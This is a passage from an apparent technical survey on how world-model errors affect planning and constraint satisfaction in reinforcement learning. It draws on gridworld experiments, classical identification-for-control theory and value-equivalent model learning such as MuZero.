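The size of that violation is specific to this problem, where the constraint requires a difference of at least 23.4 between two quantities of about 105,000. An error of 0.1% in one of them is more than four times the required difference. We would expect a similar frequency of violations in other problems, because about half of the plans that sit exactly on a limit will break it if errors are equally likely in either direction. A planner that searches for high reward may do worse, because it favours plans whose violations the model underestimates.

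A safety margin can protect against errors of a known size while barely worsening the objective. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that, for every problem in the same library, protection against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%. The size of a learned world model's error is rarely known. Shmueli and Shperberg argue that a margin based on model error would need error bounds that cannot be usefully estimated from training data, so they set the penalty weight on safety cost using the cost measured in real episodes.

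*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a definition of safety that does not depend on average error: a model is safe if it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. Model A fails this test on wet roads, where it ranks holding speed above slowing down. The standard is very hard to meet. If the comparison covers all policies that can change over time, any two transition models will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same.

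### Moving the error while keeping its total fixed

The braking models are hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues tested the same idea by building models in which they could choose where the errors occurred. Their test environment is an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent must pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour that stays fixed during each run, a bit that flips at every step, and two moving distractors.

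The planner tries all 256 sequences of four moves. It scores each predicted end state with a table of exact values, using only the six relevant numbers and rounding positions to the nearest cell. Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding random noise to the true dynamics, with separate amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and ran each model for 300 episodes. They also trained seven neural networks on logged data.

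For each model they measured the total error, averaged over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps, and a decision-relevant error,

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)², averaged over test runs,

where H = 10 is the number of steps, ŝₜⱼ is the prediction for number j at step t, and sₜⱼ is its true value. The weight wⱼ is proportional to how much the optimal value changes, on average, when number j alone changes. It is zero for the irrelevant numbers. These are four of the 48 models:

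| Noise added to the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only, four times the noise | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mainly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The second and fourth models differ by only 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. The third has twelve times the total error of the fourth but succeeds far more often. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success rate was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Among the 48 noise models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

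Part of this result follows from the design. Wang and colleagues prove that errors in the irrelevant numbers cannot affect success, because the planner never reads them. The correlation of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise they chose to add. If relevant and irrelevant errors rose and fell together across models, total error would rank the models well. The experiment shows how badly total error can rank models, but not how often this happens in practice.

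Noise of up to 0.1 of a cell per step on the relevant positions did not reduce success, but success fell to 85% at 0.2, 46% at 0.3 and 37% at 0.35. The planner rounds each position to the nearest cell, which removes small errors, but larger errors put the agent in the wrong cell. As with the 30 m limit, an error matters once it crosses a boundary that the decision depends on. Relevant noise did more harm when the planner looked further ahead, because errors accumulated over more steps.

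### One misread bit

In a second task, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other is a hazard that ends the run with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour to one with equal noise on the flipping bit, which is irrelevant in both tasks. The colour-noise model had a slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both models succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the second task, the flipping-bit model still succeeded 97% of the time, but the colour-noise model fell to 82%.

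Of the failing model's 240 runs, 35 (nearly 15%) ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time. The same model's errors had done no harm in the original task. Decision-relevant error distinguished the failing model (0.214) from the other (zero), but only after Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights for the new task. With the old weights, both models would have scored zero.

This part of the study is the closest to safe control, although the planner treated the hazard as a negative reward and had no separate cost budget.

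### A rare event that the model never learned

The learned models failed in ways that neither measure detected. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", where the truth was 1. The door opens only when this value is above 0.5, so every plan through the door appeared to fail. The agent wandered on its own side of the wall and never succeeded, although the network's total error matched that of noise models that succeeded 97% of the time.

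The problem was not visible even in the average error for the carrying number, which was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. Like the constant of 20.4 m, the prediction of 0.19 lies between the common outcome and the rare one, but much closer to the common one. The underestimate was harmless here because the agent only failed to reach the goal. If the rare event had been entry into a hazard, the same underestimate would have made a dangerous plan look safe.

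Seven other training variants also show the limits of decision-relevant error. These are the learned models in the correlations above. Success rates are averages over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Training loss | Logged moves | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20,000 | 75% ± 3 | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Extra weight on key and door events | 20,000 | 79% ± 7 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
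| Less weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 40% ± 4 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Extra weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 35% ± 10 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 20,000 | 4% ± 4 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Equal weights | 12,000 | 70% ± 5 | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Equal weights | 4,000 | 47% ± 1 | 0.187 | 0.125 |

The model with the lowest error on both measures had the worst success rate, 4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting over several steps into states unlike any in the training data. Across the seven models, each measure had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so models with higher error tended to control better. Seven models are too few to establish that relation, but the results don't support using decision-relevant error to choose between learned models.

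Putting extra weight on the key and door events gave the highest success rate, 79%, but its lead over equal weights is well within the statistical uncertainty. It more clearly improved prediction, cutting the error at those events to about a third.

Using the measure also requires knowing which parts of the state matter. For the noise models, a yes-or-no list worked as well as exact weights. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the correlation with success dropped to −0.24, no better than for total error. Adding only the colour to the correct list for the first task weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the noise models had similar errors on all of them. In the hazard task, a list without the colour would have missed the fault that sent the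 agent into the hazard.

A twelve-number world with exact values is far simpler than a robot with a camera. In one test on latent models, Min and colleagues removed all prediction error by replacing each predicted outcome with the encoded image of what really happened. On PushT, the block-pushing task, this raised the rank correlation between the planner's scores and the true physical results from 0.19 to 0.63. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero, so better prediction alone would not have helped the planner there.

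A latent model could fail on a constraint in the same way. If the encoder discards the feature that marks a hazard, the model can predict every latent perfectly and still give the planner no sign of danger. Shmueli and Shperberg trained their world model to predict cost as well as observations and reward, partly because otherwise nothing in the training loss would specifically favour keeping cost information in the latent.

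## What had control engineers already learned about fitting models for control?

Control engineers ran into the same mismatch in the 1980s, long before reinforcement learning researchers named it. They responded with identification for control, the branch of control engineering that fits a model so that the controller built from it performs well. Their main safety concern was stability, which means that a system settles after a disturbance instead of swinging or drifting further away. Stability is a hard constraint, and a model that predicts well on average can still lead an engineer to design a controller that violates it.

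In *Identification for Control*, Gevers (2005) traces maximum likelihood in control engineering to a 1965 paper. For about the next two decades, engineers usually fitted the best model they could, then designed the controller as if the model were the real system. This works if the model is exact, but the quality of an approximate model depends on where its errors are and what it is for. In *Optimal Experimental Designs with Respect to the Intended Model Application*, Gevers and Ljung (1986) showed how to choose an experiment that minimises the performance lost to model error. Interest grew quickly after 1990, and Gevers cites an estimate of about 1,500 papers on the subject between 1991 and 2003.

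### Systems that look alike until the loop closes

Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* gives a standard example of this problem in the chapter *Robust Performance*. The example uses transfer functions, which describe how a linear system responds to sine waves. For a transfer function P(s), the value P(iω) is a complex number that describes the response at frequency ω. Its magnitude is the factor by which the system amplifies the wave, and its angle is the phase shift.

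Under unit feedback, the input to the system is the desired output minus the actual output. The closed loop has the transfer function P/(1 + P), and it is stable if every root of 1 + P(s) = 0 has a negative real part. The table compares three systems.

| System | Response to a constant input of 1, without feedback | Equation for the roots under unit feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/(s + 1) | Levels off at 100 | s + 101 = 0 | Stable |
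| 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | Levels off at 100 | (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0 | Unstable |
| 100/(s − 1) | Grows without limit | s + 99 = 0 | Stable |

Without feedback, the outputs of the first two systems never differ by more than about 4.5, or 4.5% of their final value. To see why feedback makes the second one unstable, multiply out its equation and scale it by 1,600:

s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0.

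By the Routh test, a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c with positive coefficients is stable only if ab > c. Here ab is 81 × 1,680 = 136,080 and c is 161,600, so the system is unstable. It would be stable if the 100 in its numerator were below about 84.

Without feedback, the first and third systems respond very differently. After two seconds, the first has reached 86 and the third 639. With feedback, they become 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which settle at 0.99 and 1.01.

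An engineer with ordinary test data could easily choose the wrong model. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the first system's response and notes that the data would barely distinguish it from the second. A better comparison is the Vinnicombe metric, or ν-gap, which measures how different two systems are under feedback. Provided the pair meets a technical condition, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

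|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

and otherwise it is 1. JuliaControl computes 0.89 for the first two systems and 0.02 for the first and third. (The textbook gives 0.98 for the first two, but evaluating the formula directly supports 0.89.) The ν-gap also comes with a guarantee. If a controller stabilises the model with a margin m, measured on a matching scale, it also stabilises any real system within a ν-gap of m.

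Skelton had drawn the general lesson in 1989, and Gevers restates it in *Modelling, Identification and Control*. Arbitrarily small modelling errors can cause arbitrarily bad performance under feedback, and a model with larger errors without feedback does not necessarily have larger errors with it. A model's accuracy under feedback can also depend on the controller. Suppose the real system is 1/(s + 1) and the model is 1/s, whose output grows forever under a constant input. With a feedback gain of 100, the model predicts that the output will settle at 1, and it actually settles at 0.99. With a gain of 1, the model still predicts 1, but the output settles at 0.5.

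### Which errors threaten stability?

Errors matter most near the crossover frequency, where the loop stops amplifying signals and starts to weaken them. *Robust Performance* gives a sufficient condition for stability. Let δ(ω) be the model's relative error at frequency ω, and let T = PC/(1 + PC) be the closed-loop response with controller C, calculated from the model. The real closed loop is stable if the designed one is, the error adds no instability of its own, and

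|δ(ω)| < 1/|T(iω)| at every frequency.

In the chapter's example of a car's cruise control, the model could be wrong by up to 100% at very low frequencies and 510% at 5 radians per second. The tightest limit is 87%, at 0.35 radians per second. The chapter concludes that a simple model is often good enough if it is accurate around crossover, except in systems with many resonances.

The same test can be applied to the first pair of systems, with 100/(s + 1) as the model and the unstable system as reality. The relative error is only 5% at 1 radian per second, and it exceeds the limit only between about 33 and 55 radians per second, or roughly 5 to 9 cycles per second. A constant test input contains little power at those frequencies, so its results reveal little about the error that matters. An average can easily miss errors in such a narrow band, just as it can miss the errors in rare states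 that were decisive in the braking example.

### What the prediction loss weights

For linear systems, we can write down exactly how the prediction loss weights different errors. Suppose the real system is y = G₀u + v, where u is the input, y the output and v noise. The model consists of a transfer function G_θ and a noise model H_θ, which describes how the noise is spread over frequencies. The one-step prediction error is then

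ε = H_θ⁻¹ [(G₀ − G_θ)u + v].

With plenty of data, and an input unrelated to the noise, the mean squared prediction error approaches

V(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ ( |G₀ − G_θ|² Φ_u + Φ_v ) / |H_θ|² dω,

where Φ_u and Φ_v are the power of the input and the noise at each frequency. If the noise model is fixed, the model's error at each frequency has the weight Φ_u/|H|². An experiment that puts no power into some band leaves the model free to be wrong there. A noise model that expects strong noise in a band has a similar effect, because the fit then discounts errors there.

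The second effect can be large. A common linear model called ARX predicts the next output from recent measured outputs and inputs. Its noise model is H = 1/A, where A contains the coefficients on past outputs, so the weight includes a factor of |A|². One of Gevers's example systems has

A = 1 − 1.4z⁻¹ + 0.45z⁻²,

where z⁻¹ means "one step earlier". For a constant signal, |A|² is 0.05² = 0.0025. For the fastest oscillation that the sampled data can represent, it is 2.85² = 8.1. With equal input power at all frequencies, the loss therefore counts the fastest errors more than 3,000 times as heavily as the slowest. Slow errors count for little because each prediction starts from measured outputs, which already include any slow drift. A neural world model trained on one-step error also predicts from measured states, so it may well have a similar bias. In a long simulated run, however, the model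 has to work from its own earlier predictions, and slow errors can build up.

### Why data from a running controller help

Now suppose the engineer collects data while a controller C is running, and excites the system by varying the reference r, the desired output. The input is no longer a free choice. Leaving out noise, it is u = C S₀ r, where

S₀ = 1/(1 + G₀C)

is the sensitivity function of the real closed loop. If D is a filter that the engineer applies to the data before fitting, and the noise model is fixed at 1, the loss becomes

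V(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ |G₀ − G_θ|² |C S₀|² |D|² Φ_r dω.

What the engineer really wants is a small difference between the closed-loop behaviour of the model and that of the real system. With Ŝ for the model's sensitivity function, that difference is

G₀C/(1 + G₀C) − G_θC/(1 + G_θC) = (G₀ − G_θ) C S₀ Ŝ.

The two expressions match if the engineer chooses |D|²Φ_r = |Ŝ|². The fit then directly minimises the mean squared control error. The factor S₀ depends on the unknown real system, so the engineer cannot calculate it in advance, but data collected under feedback include it automatically.

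To see where this weighting puts the accuracy, write the difference as the relative error in G₀ multiplied by T₀Ŝ, where T₀ = G₀C/(1 + G₀C). The factor T₀ is small at high frequencies, where the loop barely responds. The factor Ŝ is small at low frequencies, where feedback corrects the error. Their product is largest in between. For the system 100/(s + 1) with unit feedback, a 10% error in the model has these effects:

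| Frequency (radians per second) | Change in the closed-loop response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 101 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

The percentages are relative to the reference signal. Crossover is at about 100 radians per second, where the error matters 50 times as much as at either end of the table.

Engineers had long preferred to switch the controller off before collecting data. By 1995, when Van den Hof and Schrama surveyed the subject, a growing body of work favoured leaving it on, but most of the arguments were heuristic and relied on simulations. In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) proved that the best experiment keeps a controller running, for a broad class of controllers that depend smoothly on the model. The proof assumes that the model can represent the real system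 exactly, so that noise is the only source of error. For two standard types of design, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal controller, which nobody can compute without already knowing the system.

As a practical compromise, they therefore proposed collecting some data without feedback, designing a controller from them, and collecting the rest with that controller running. With enough data, this beats an experiment of the same length without feedback. In simulations with 1,000 data points, the two-stage experiment did almost as well as the ideal one for most ways of dividing the data. The experiment without feedback lost 14 times as much performance as the ideal one in one setting and 74 times as much in another. Much of that gap arose because the ideal experiment used a stronger input signal, with 9 times the variance in the first setting and 54 times in the second.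 With equal input variance, the ideal experiment still improved performance by more than 50%.

Those averages exclude the runs that matter most for safety, in which the controller made the real system unstable. This could happen if the first stage was too short and the model was therefore poor. Hjalmarsson and colleagues counted these failures separately.

### Identify, redesign, repeat

The best data for fitting the model come from running the final controller, but the design of that controller depends on the model. Schrama argued in 1992 that this circularity makes iteration necessary. In the resulting schemes, engineers fit a model, design a controller from it, run that controller to collect new data, and repeat. The model-based reinforcement learning loop described earlier has the same structure.

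Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers showed in 1995 that these schemes do not generally converge to the best achievable performance. Let F(θ, φ) be the filtered prediction error of model θ on data collected with a controller designed from model φ. Good control requires a small F(θ, θ), since the controller in use is designed from the same model. But each iteration holds the data fixed and minimises F(θ, θ_old) over θ, which does not account for how a new model changes the controller and therefore the data. The process can therefore stop at a model that fits the data from its own controller as well as possible, although another model would give better control.

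Gevers also warns that the iterations may settle on a controller that makes the real system unstable, or pass through one on the way to a good result. Researchers responded with checks that engineers can run before switching to a new controller. Most of these checks limit how far the new controller may differ from the current one, because the data describe the system's behaviour under the current one. The policy term in the simulation lemma similarly grows as a policy moves away from the data.

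Industry adopted the schemes quickly despite these problems. Process plants already produced large amounts of data under feedback, and their engineers had never liked switching controllers off for tests. According to one assessment that Gevers cites, most of the improvement came after the first round of fitting under feedback. Iterative redesign is now textbook material, and *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) has sections on it.

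A simple model can work well for control if it is fitted for that purpose, as one was for a compact disc player. The player uses two control loops to keep its laser on the track and in focus. A detailed model of the mechanism would need about 150 internal state variables, a number called the model's order. In 1993, De Callafon, Van den Hof and Steinbuch used a criterion designed for control to fit a model of order 16 to 2,000 samples taken under feedback. Gevers reports that the model gave excellent control, whereas a controller of order 150 would have been practically useless.

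### From one model to a set of models

Even a model with its errors in the right places is a single guess, and a controller designed as if it were true has no protection against the errors that remain. In the second half of the 1990s, attention moved to uncertainty sets, which contain all the models that are reasonably consistent with the data. Robust control then looks for a controller that stabilises every model in the set 𝒟 and has the best worst case:

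choose C to minimise the largest J(G, C) over all G in 𝒟,

where J is the control cost. If the real system is in the set, the stability guarantee applies to it too. For a CMDP, the equivalent would be to require J_C(π) ≤ d under every model in the set, instead of under the single most likely one.

Standard identification provides such a set if the model class contains the real system. With enough data, the estimated parameters θ̂ are approximately Gaussian around the true ones, with a covariance matrix P that the engineer can estimate. The true parameters then have a 95% probability of lying in the ellipsoid

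(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < χ²,

where χ² is a constant that depends on the number of parameters. More data shrink the ellipsoid, and the choice of experiment changes its shape.

Gevers describes a simulation in which the shape makes a large practical difference. The real system, the ARX example above, is stable for feedback gains below 2.2. The task is to find the highest gain that stabilises every model in the 95% ellipsoid. Each experiment collected 1,000 data points and was tuned to give the same output variance. The results are averages over 100 runs.

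| Data collected | Highest gain judged safe | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 1.36 | 0.12 |
| With a feedback gain of 1 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| True limit | 2.2 | – |

Staying safe meant giving up 38% of the usable range in the experiment without feedback and 7% in the one with feedback. Both experiments used the same fitting method and the same amount of data. Part of the advantage again came from stronger excitation, since the reference signal had 18 times the variance of the input used without feedback. But feedback allowed this stronger signal without larger swings in the output.

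This result is more relevant to constraints than most experiments on objective mismatch, because it measures how cautious a controller must be to have a given probability of staying stable. But it is an easy case, with few parameters and a model of exactly the right form. For models that are too simple, researchers developed ways to include the resulting bias in the set, but some of these methods gave very conservative bounds.

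As of 2005, researchers had not agreed on what makes an uncertainty set suitable for control. One proposal was that many controllers should work for every model in the set. Gevers objected that having more such controllers does not necessarily make it easier to design a good one. Another proposal was that the worst case in the set should be close to the central model's prediction, but this depends heavily on which controller the engineer has in mind.

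### Experiments designed for the task

Because the experiment shapes the uncertainty set, researchers returned to a subject from the 1970s, the design of optimal experiments. The early methods tried to make the parameter estimates accurate in general, for example by minimising the determinant of P. Task-optimal design instead minimises

tr(W P),

the trace of P after multiplication by a matrix W, which gives more weight to the parameter errors that harm control most. The formula follows from a simple approximation. Near the best controller, the performance lost to a small parameter error e is roughly proportional to eᵀWe, and the average of eᵀWe is tr(WP).

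The approximation works for reward because performance is flat at its peak, so a small error in the controller barely reduces it. But when a plan sits exactly on a cost budget, its true cost changes in direct proportion to the error, and even a tiny error can push it over the limit, as in the PILOT4 problem. A better experiment therefore makes violations smaller but no less frequent.

"Least costly" identification is better suited to constraints. The engineer first sets the required stability and performance, then looks for the experiment that uses the least test-signal power, or disturbs normal operation the least, while still giving an uncertainty set small enough to guarantee them. The savings could be considerable, since model development accounts for 75% of the cost of an advanced control project, according to a common estimate that Gevers quotes.

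All these designs are hard to apply because the best experiment depends on the unknown system. The usual solution is to fit a rough model first and use it to design the main experiment. Gevers cites two test problems, a chemical process and a flexible mechanical structure, in which this two-step method brought significant savings. However, the theory still assumed that the model class contained the real system, and he called the case of an overly simple model a real challenge for the future.

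### What does not carry over to neural models?

The frequency analysis depends on linearity. A linear system responds to each frequency separately, and its frequency response does not depend on the size of the signal or the current state. In a nonlinear system, frequencies mix, and a model may be accurate in one region of states and badly wrong in another. A neural world model therefore has no single crossover frequency at which extra accuracy would make it safe. The nearest equivalent is the set of states where a small model error would change whether a plan meets its constraint. Those states change with the policy and the cost function, and finding them can be as hard as learning the model.

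The ellipsoid is also difficult to transfer to neural networks. It relies on a model with the right structure, a clear best set of parameters and enough data for the Gaussian approximation to hold. A neural network usually has many parameter settings that give the same predictions, so there is no single true θ for the ellipsoid to contain. Engineers often train an ensemble of networks instead and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But the networks may all make the same mistake where data are missing, so their disagreement does not provide a 95% guarantee.

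The advice to collect data under the current controller only partly applies to neural world models. Following it gives the model data from the states that the policy visits. For a linear system, those data are enough to predict behaviour elsewhere because the same equations apply everywhere, but a neural model doesn't have that structure to rely on. If a robot learns to stay away from a forbidden zone, its model will therefore have few data for predicting costs near the zone's edge.

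## What must a model get right for its value estimates to be right?

A planner that works with a value function uses the transition model only to calculate the average value of the next state. If the model gets that average right, the value estimates are right too, however badly it predicts the state itself. Several training losses therefore compare values instead of states. The best-known system to use one is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games with a model that doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like.

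### One number per state and action

In the Bellman equation, the model appears only in the expected value of the next state. With known rewards, putting a learned model p̂ in place of p changes the result for state s and action a by

γ Σ [p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

summed over all possible next states s′.

In an environment with 1,000 states, the model has 999 free probabilities for each state and action, but only one weighted sum of their errors affects the value update.

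A model can confuse two next states of equal value without harming its value estimates. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that likelihood training still penalises this confusion. But a tiny error in a car's predicted position can cause a large value error if it makes the model wrong about whether the car hits a wall.

This measure reverses the ranking of the two braking models from the earlier example. Suppose a collision brings a reward of −100, everything else brings 0, and each model is scored on the value it gives to holding speed. Model A misses the collision on every wet road, so its value is wrong by 100 each time and its mean squared error is 0.02 × 100² = 200. Model B predicts every collision correctly, so its error is zero. The ranking reverses only because the collision is part of the reward, whereas a CMDP counts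 it as a separate cost.

### Training against the worst value function

The difficulty is that nobody knows V before planning. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to prepare the model for every value function that the planner might produce. Their method, value-aware model learning, takes a class F of value functions and minimises

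Σ ν(s, a) · max over V in F of | Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) |²,

where the outer sum runs over states and actions, and ν is usually their distribution in the data.

A model that does very well on likelihood also does well on this loss. If no function in F exceeds V_max in size, the error in the expected next value is at most V_max √(2 KL), where KL is the model's KL divergence in that state. But this guarantee is loose. With V_max = 100 and a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows an error of about 14. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) gives an extreme case in which F contains only constant functions. The value-aware loss is then zero for every model, even one with an enormous KL divergence.

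The loss changes how training measures the error in a state but not how often training counts that state. A rare state can therefore influence the fit only if the value error there is large, as it was for model A.

### Using the current value estimate

Minimising a worst case is hard unless F is simple, for instance if every function in it is a weighted sum of fixed features. Farahmand avoided the problem in 2018 by looking at how planners compute values. Value iteration starts from a rough value function V₀ and improves it step by step to V₁, V₂ and so on. To compute V₁ correctly, the model only has to be right about V₀. The iterative version of the method therefore refits the model at every step k:

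1. Collect new transitions from the real environment.
2. Choose p̂ to minimise the average of [V_k(s′) − Σ p̂(x | s, a) V_k(x)]² over the logged transitions, where x runs over the possible next states.
3. Use p̂ to compute V_{k+1}, and return to step 1.

Step 2 is an ordinary regression with the number V_k(s′) as its target. Farahmand proved that, as the data grow, the model's error in expected next value approaches that of the best model in the class. Likelihood training doesn't guarantee this, because the model with the lowest KL divergence may not have the lowest value error.

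A further theorem bounds how much return the final policy loses compared with the optimal one. After K steps, the average loss is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C × (ε + γe) + 2γᴷ R_max ].

Here e is the largest error in the model's expected next value over the K steps, and ε is the largest error in fitting the value function. The coefficient C is at least 1 and grows as future policies visit states that are rarer in the data. If those policies can reach states that the data never cover, C is infinite.

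Farahmand's bound still contains the squared horizon from the simulation lemma. At γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying the model error is 19,800, so even with C = 1, a perfect value fit and a very large K, a model error of 0.01 allows a loss of 196, almost the full range of 200 for rewards no larger than 1 in size. The method trains the model to reduce the error that matters for value estimates, but the guarantee is as weak as before, and poor data coverage can still make it uninformative. The paper leaves experiments to later work.

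### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which models are good enough, whatever loss produced them. They write T_π v for the Bellman update of a function v under a policy π, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with v in place of V. Let T̃_π be the same update computed with the learned model. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

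T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from the model as from the real environment.

If a model's rewards are right and it is equivalent for the functions in 𝒱, it is also equivalent for every weighted sum of them (the span of 𝒱). Expectations are linear, so a model that gives the correct expected next value for v₁ and v₂ also gives the correct one for 3v₁ − 2v₂. If the model learns the rewards too, its errors in reward and in next value can cancel for v₁ but not for 2v₁. Adding the zero function to 𝒱 rules this out, because it forces the rewards to be right. Equivalence extends across policies in a similar way, since every policy is a mixture of actions in each state. With three actions, three policies that each always take a different action are enough to cover all policies.

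These results make it possible to count how much freedom remains. For known rewards, |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent transition models has a dimension of at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk).

Catch, one of the test tasks, has 250 states and 3 actions. With m = 3, the bound is 187,500 − 750k, so each new function removes 750 dimensions, one for every pair of state and action. At k = 250 only the true model is left, and if the model class doesn't contain it, the set is empty.

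A model that has to be right for every policy and every function must copy the environment exactly. A model can be simpler if it only has to be right for some functions, but this requires knowing which functions the planner will never need.

### When likelihood picks the wrong action

Grimm and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It has three states, and arriving in state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b, which lead to states 1, 2 and 3 with the probabilities below. The model class cannot represent action a because it always gives states 1 and 3 the same probability.

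| | Action a | Action b | Reward per step, always a | Reward per step, always b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.63 | a |
| Likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | b |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | a |

The reward columns follow from the probabilities. If the chance of staying in state 1 is q, the agent earns 1/(2 − q) per step in the long run.

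States 2 and 3 always have the same value, so every value function here is a weighted sum of a constant and the function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. Any model whose probabilities add up to 1 gives the correct expected value for a constant. The value-equivalence loss therefore depends only on the other function, and minimizing it brings the model's probability of staying in state 1 as close to the true one as the model class allows. Likelihood training instead matches the probability of reaching state 2, which doesn't matter, and an agent that relies on the resulting model loses 12.5% of its reward.

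The value-equivalence model gives zero probability to a transition that happens 40% of the time under action a. Its log-likelihood is therefore minus infinity, but planning with it still leads to the right action. It would be dangerous if state 2 were forbidden and the reward didn't reflect that.

Grimm and colleagues ran their larger experiments on Catch (a paddle has to intercept a falling ball), Four Rooms (a maze with 68 states) and cart-pole. They collected 1,000,000 transitions with a random policy and fitted models of limited capacity. In Catch and Four Rooms, they limited the rank of the transition matrix, which in effect sends every transition through a small number of intermediate nodes. A full matrix for one action in Catch has 62,500 entries, while a rank-10 matrix needs only 5,000 parameters.

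In the main comparisons on Four Rooms and Catch, value-equivalence models led to better policies than likelihood models at every capacity, and the advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. However, the value-equivalence models benefited from information that the likelihood models lacked. The functions in 𝒱 were the true value functions of randomly chosen policies, which the team computed from the real environment.

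Other runs removed this advantage by drawing 𝒱 from the functions that the agent's own value estimator could represent. In cart-pole, these were five random neural networks, replaced at every training step. Value equivalence still did much better overall. The results support the claim that a model's capacity, when limited, should be used to get values right. They are weaker evidence about large models, and they hardly test the effect of scarce data, because the experiments used a million random transitions on small tasks.

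### Proper value equivalence

Value equivalence asks for more than a planner needs, because it tests each policy on every function in 𝒱. In 2021, the same group proposed a weaker condition. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. This amounts to

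T̃_π v_π = v_π for every π in Π,

so the model has to be right only about each policy's own value function.

If the condition holds for all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Let π̂ be optimal in the model and π* optimal in the environment. In the model, π̂ has at least as high a value as π* in every state. Since the model's values for both policies are correct, the same is true in the environment.

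Including the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is enough because at least one of them is optimal. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, since it might be the only optimal policy. Four Rooms has 4⁶⁸ deterministic policies, or about 10⁴¹, so no algorithm can check them one by one. The guarantee covers only expected return. Risk measures such as CVaR depend on the spread of returns, which the condition does not constrain.

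Proper value equivalence still allows more than one model when it includes every policy and every value function, whereas ordinary value equivalence allows only one. Grimm and colleagues show a model of Four Rooms in which the agent often moves diagonally, which is impossible in the real maze, but these errors cancel out so that every policy keeps its true value.

The extra freedom comes partly from features that don't affect the task. Suppose a robot in a corridor of three cells gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 3. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. A lamp on the wall switches on or off at random at every step. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is always to go right, and cells 1, 2 and 3 have values of 8.1, 9 and 10.

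Another model gets the robot's movement right, but in it the lamp never changes, so it gives zero probability to half of the transitions that actually occur. Moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, which is worth 9 whether the lamp is on or off, so the expected next value is 9 both in the model and in reality. The planner still finds the optimal policy.

The model gives the wrong value for policies that depend on the lamp. Suppose the robot goes right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. The lamp never changes in the model, so a robot that starts in cell 3 with the lamp on stays there forever, and its value is 10. In reality the robot drifts up and down the corridor, and the value is about 4.9. Freezing the lamp is harmless for policies that ignore it. Grimm and colleagues make the same restriction in their theorem on irrelevant features, which requires that no policy in the set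 has a value that depends on those features.

### What MuZero's loss does

MuZero uses an encoder to turn the current observation into a latent z₀. Its model then takes the K actions that the agent really carried out and produces the latents z₁ to z_K, predicting a reward and a value at each. Grimm and colleagues write a simplified version of the loss as

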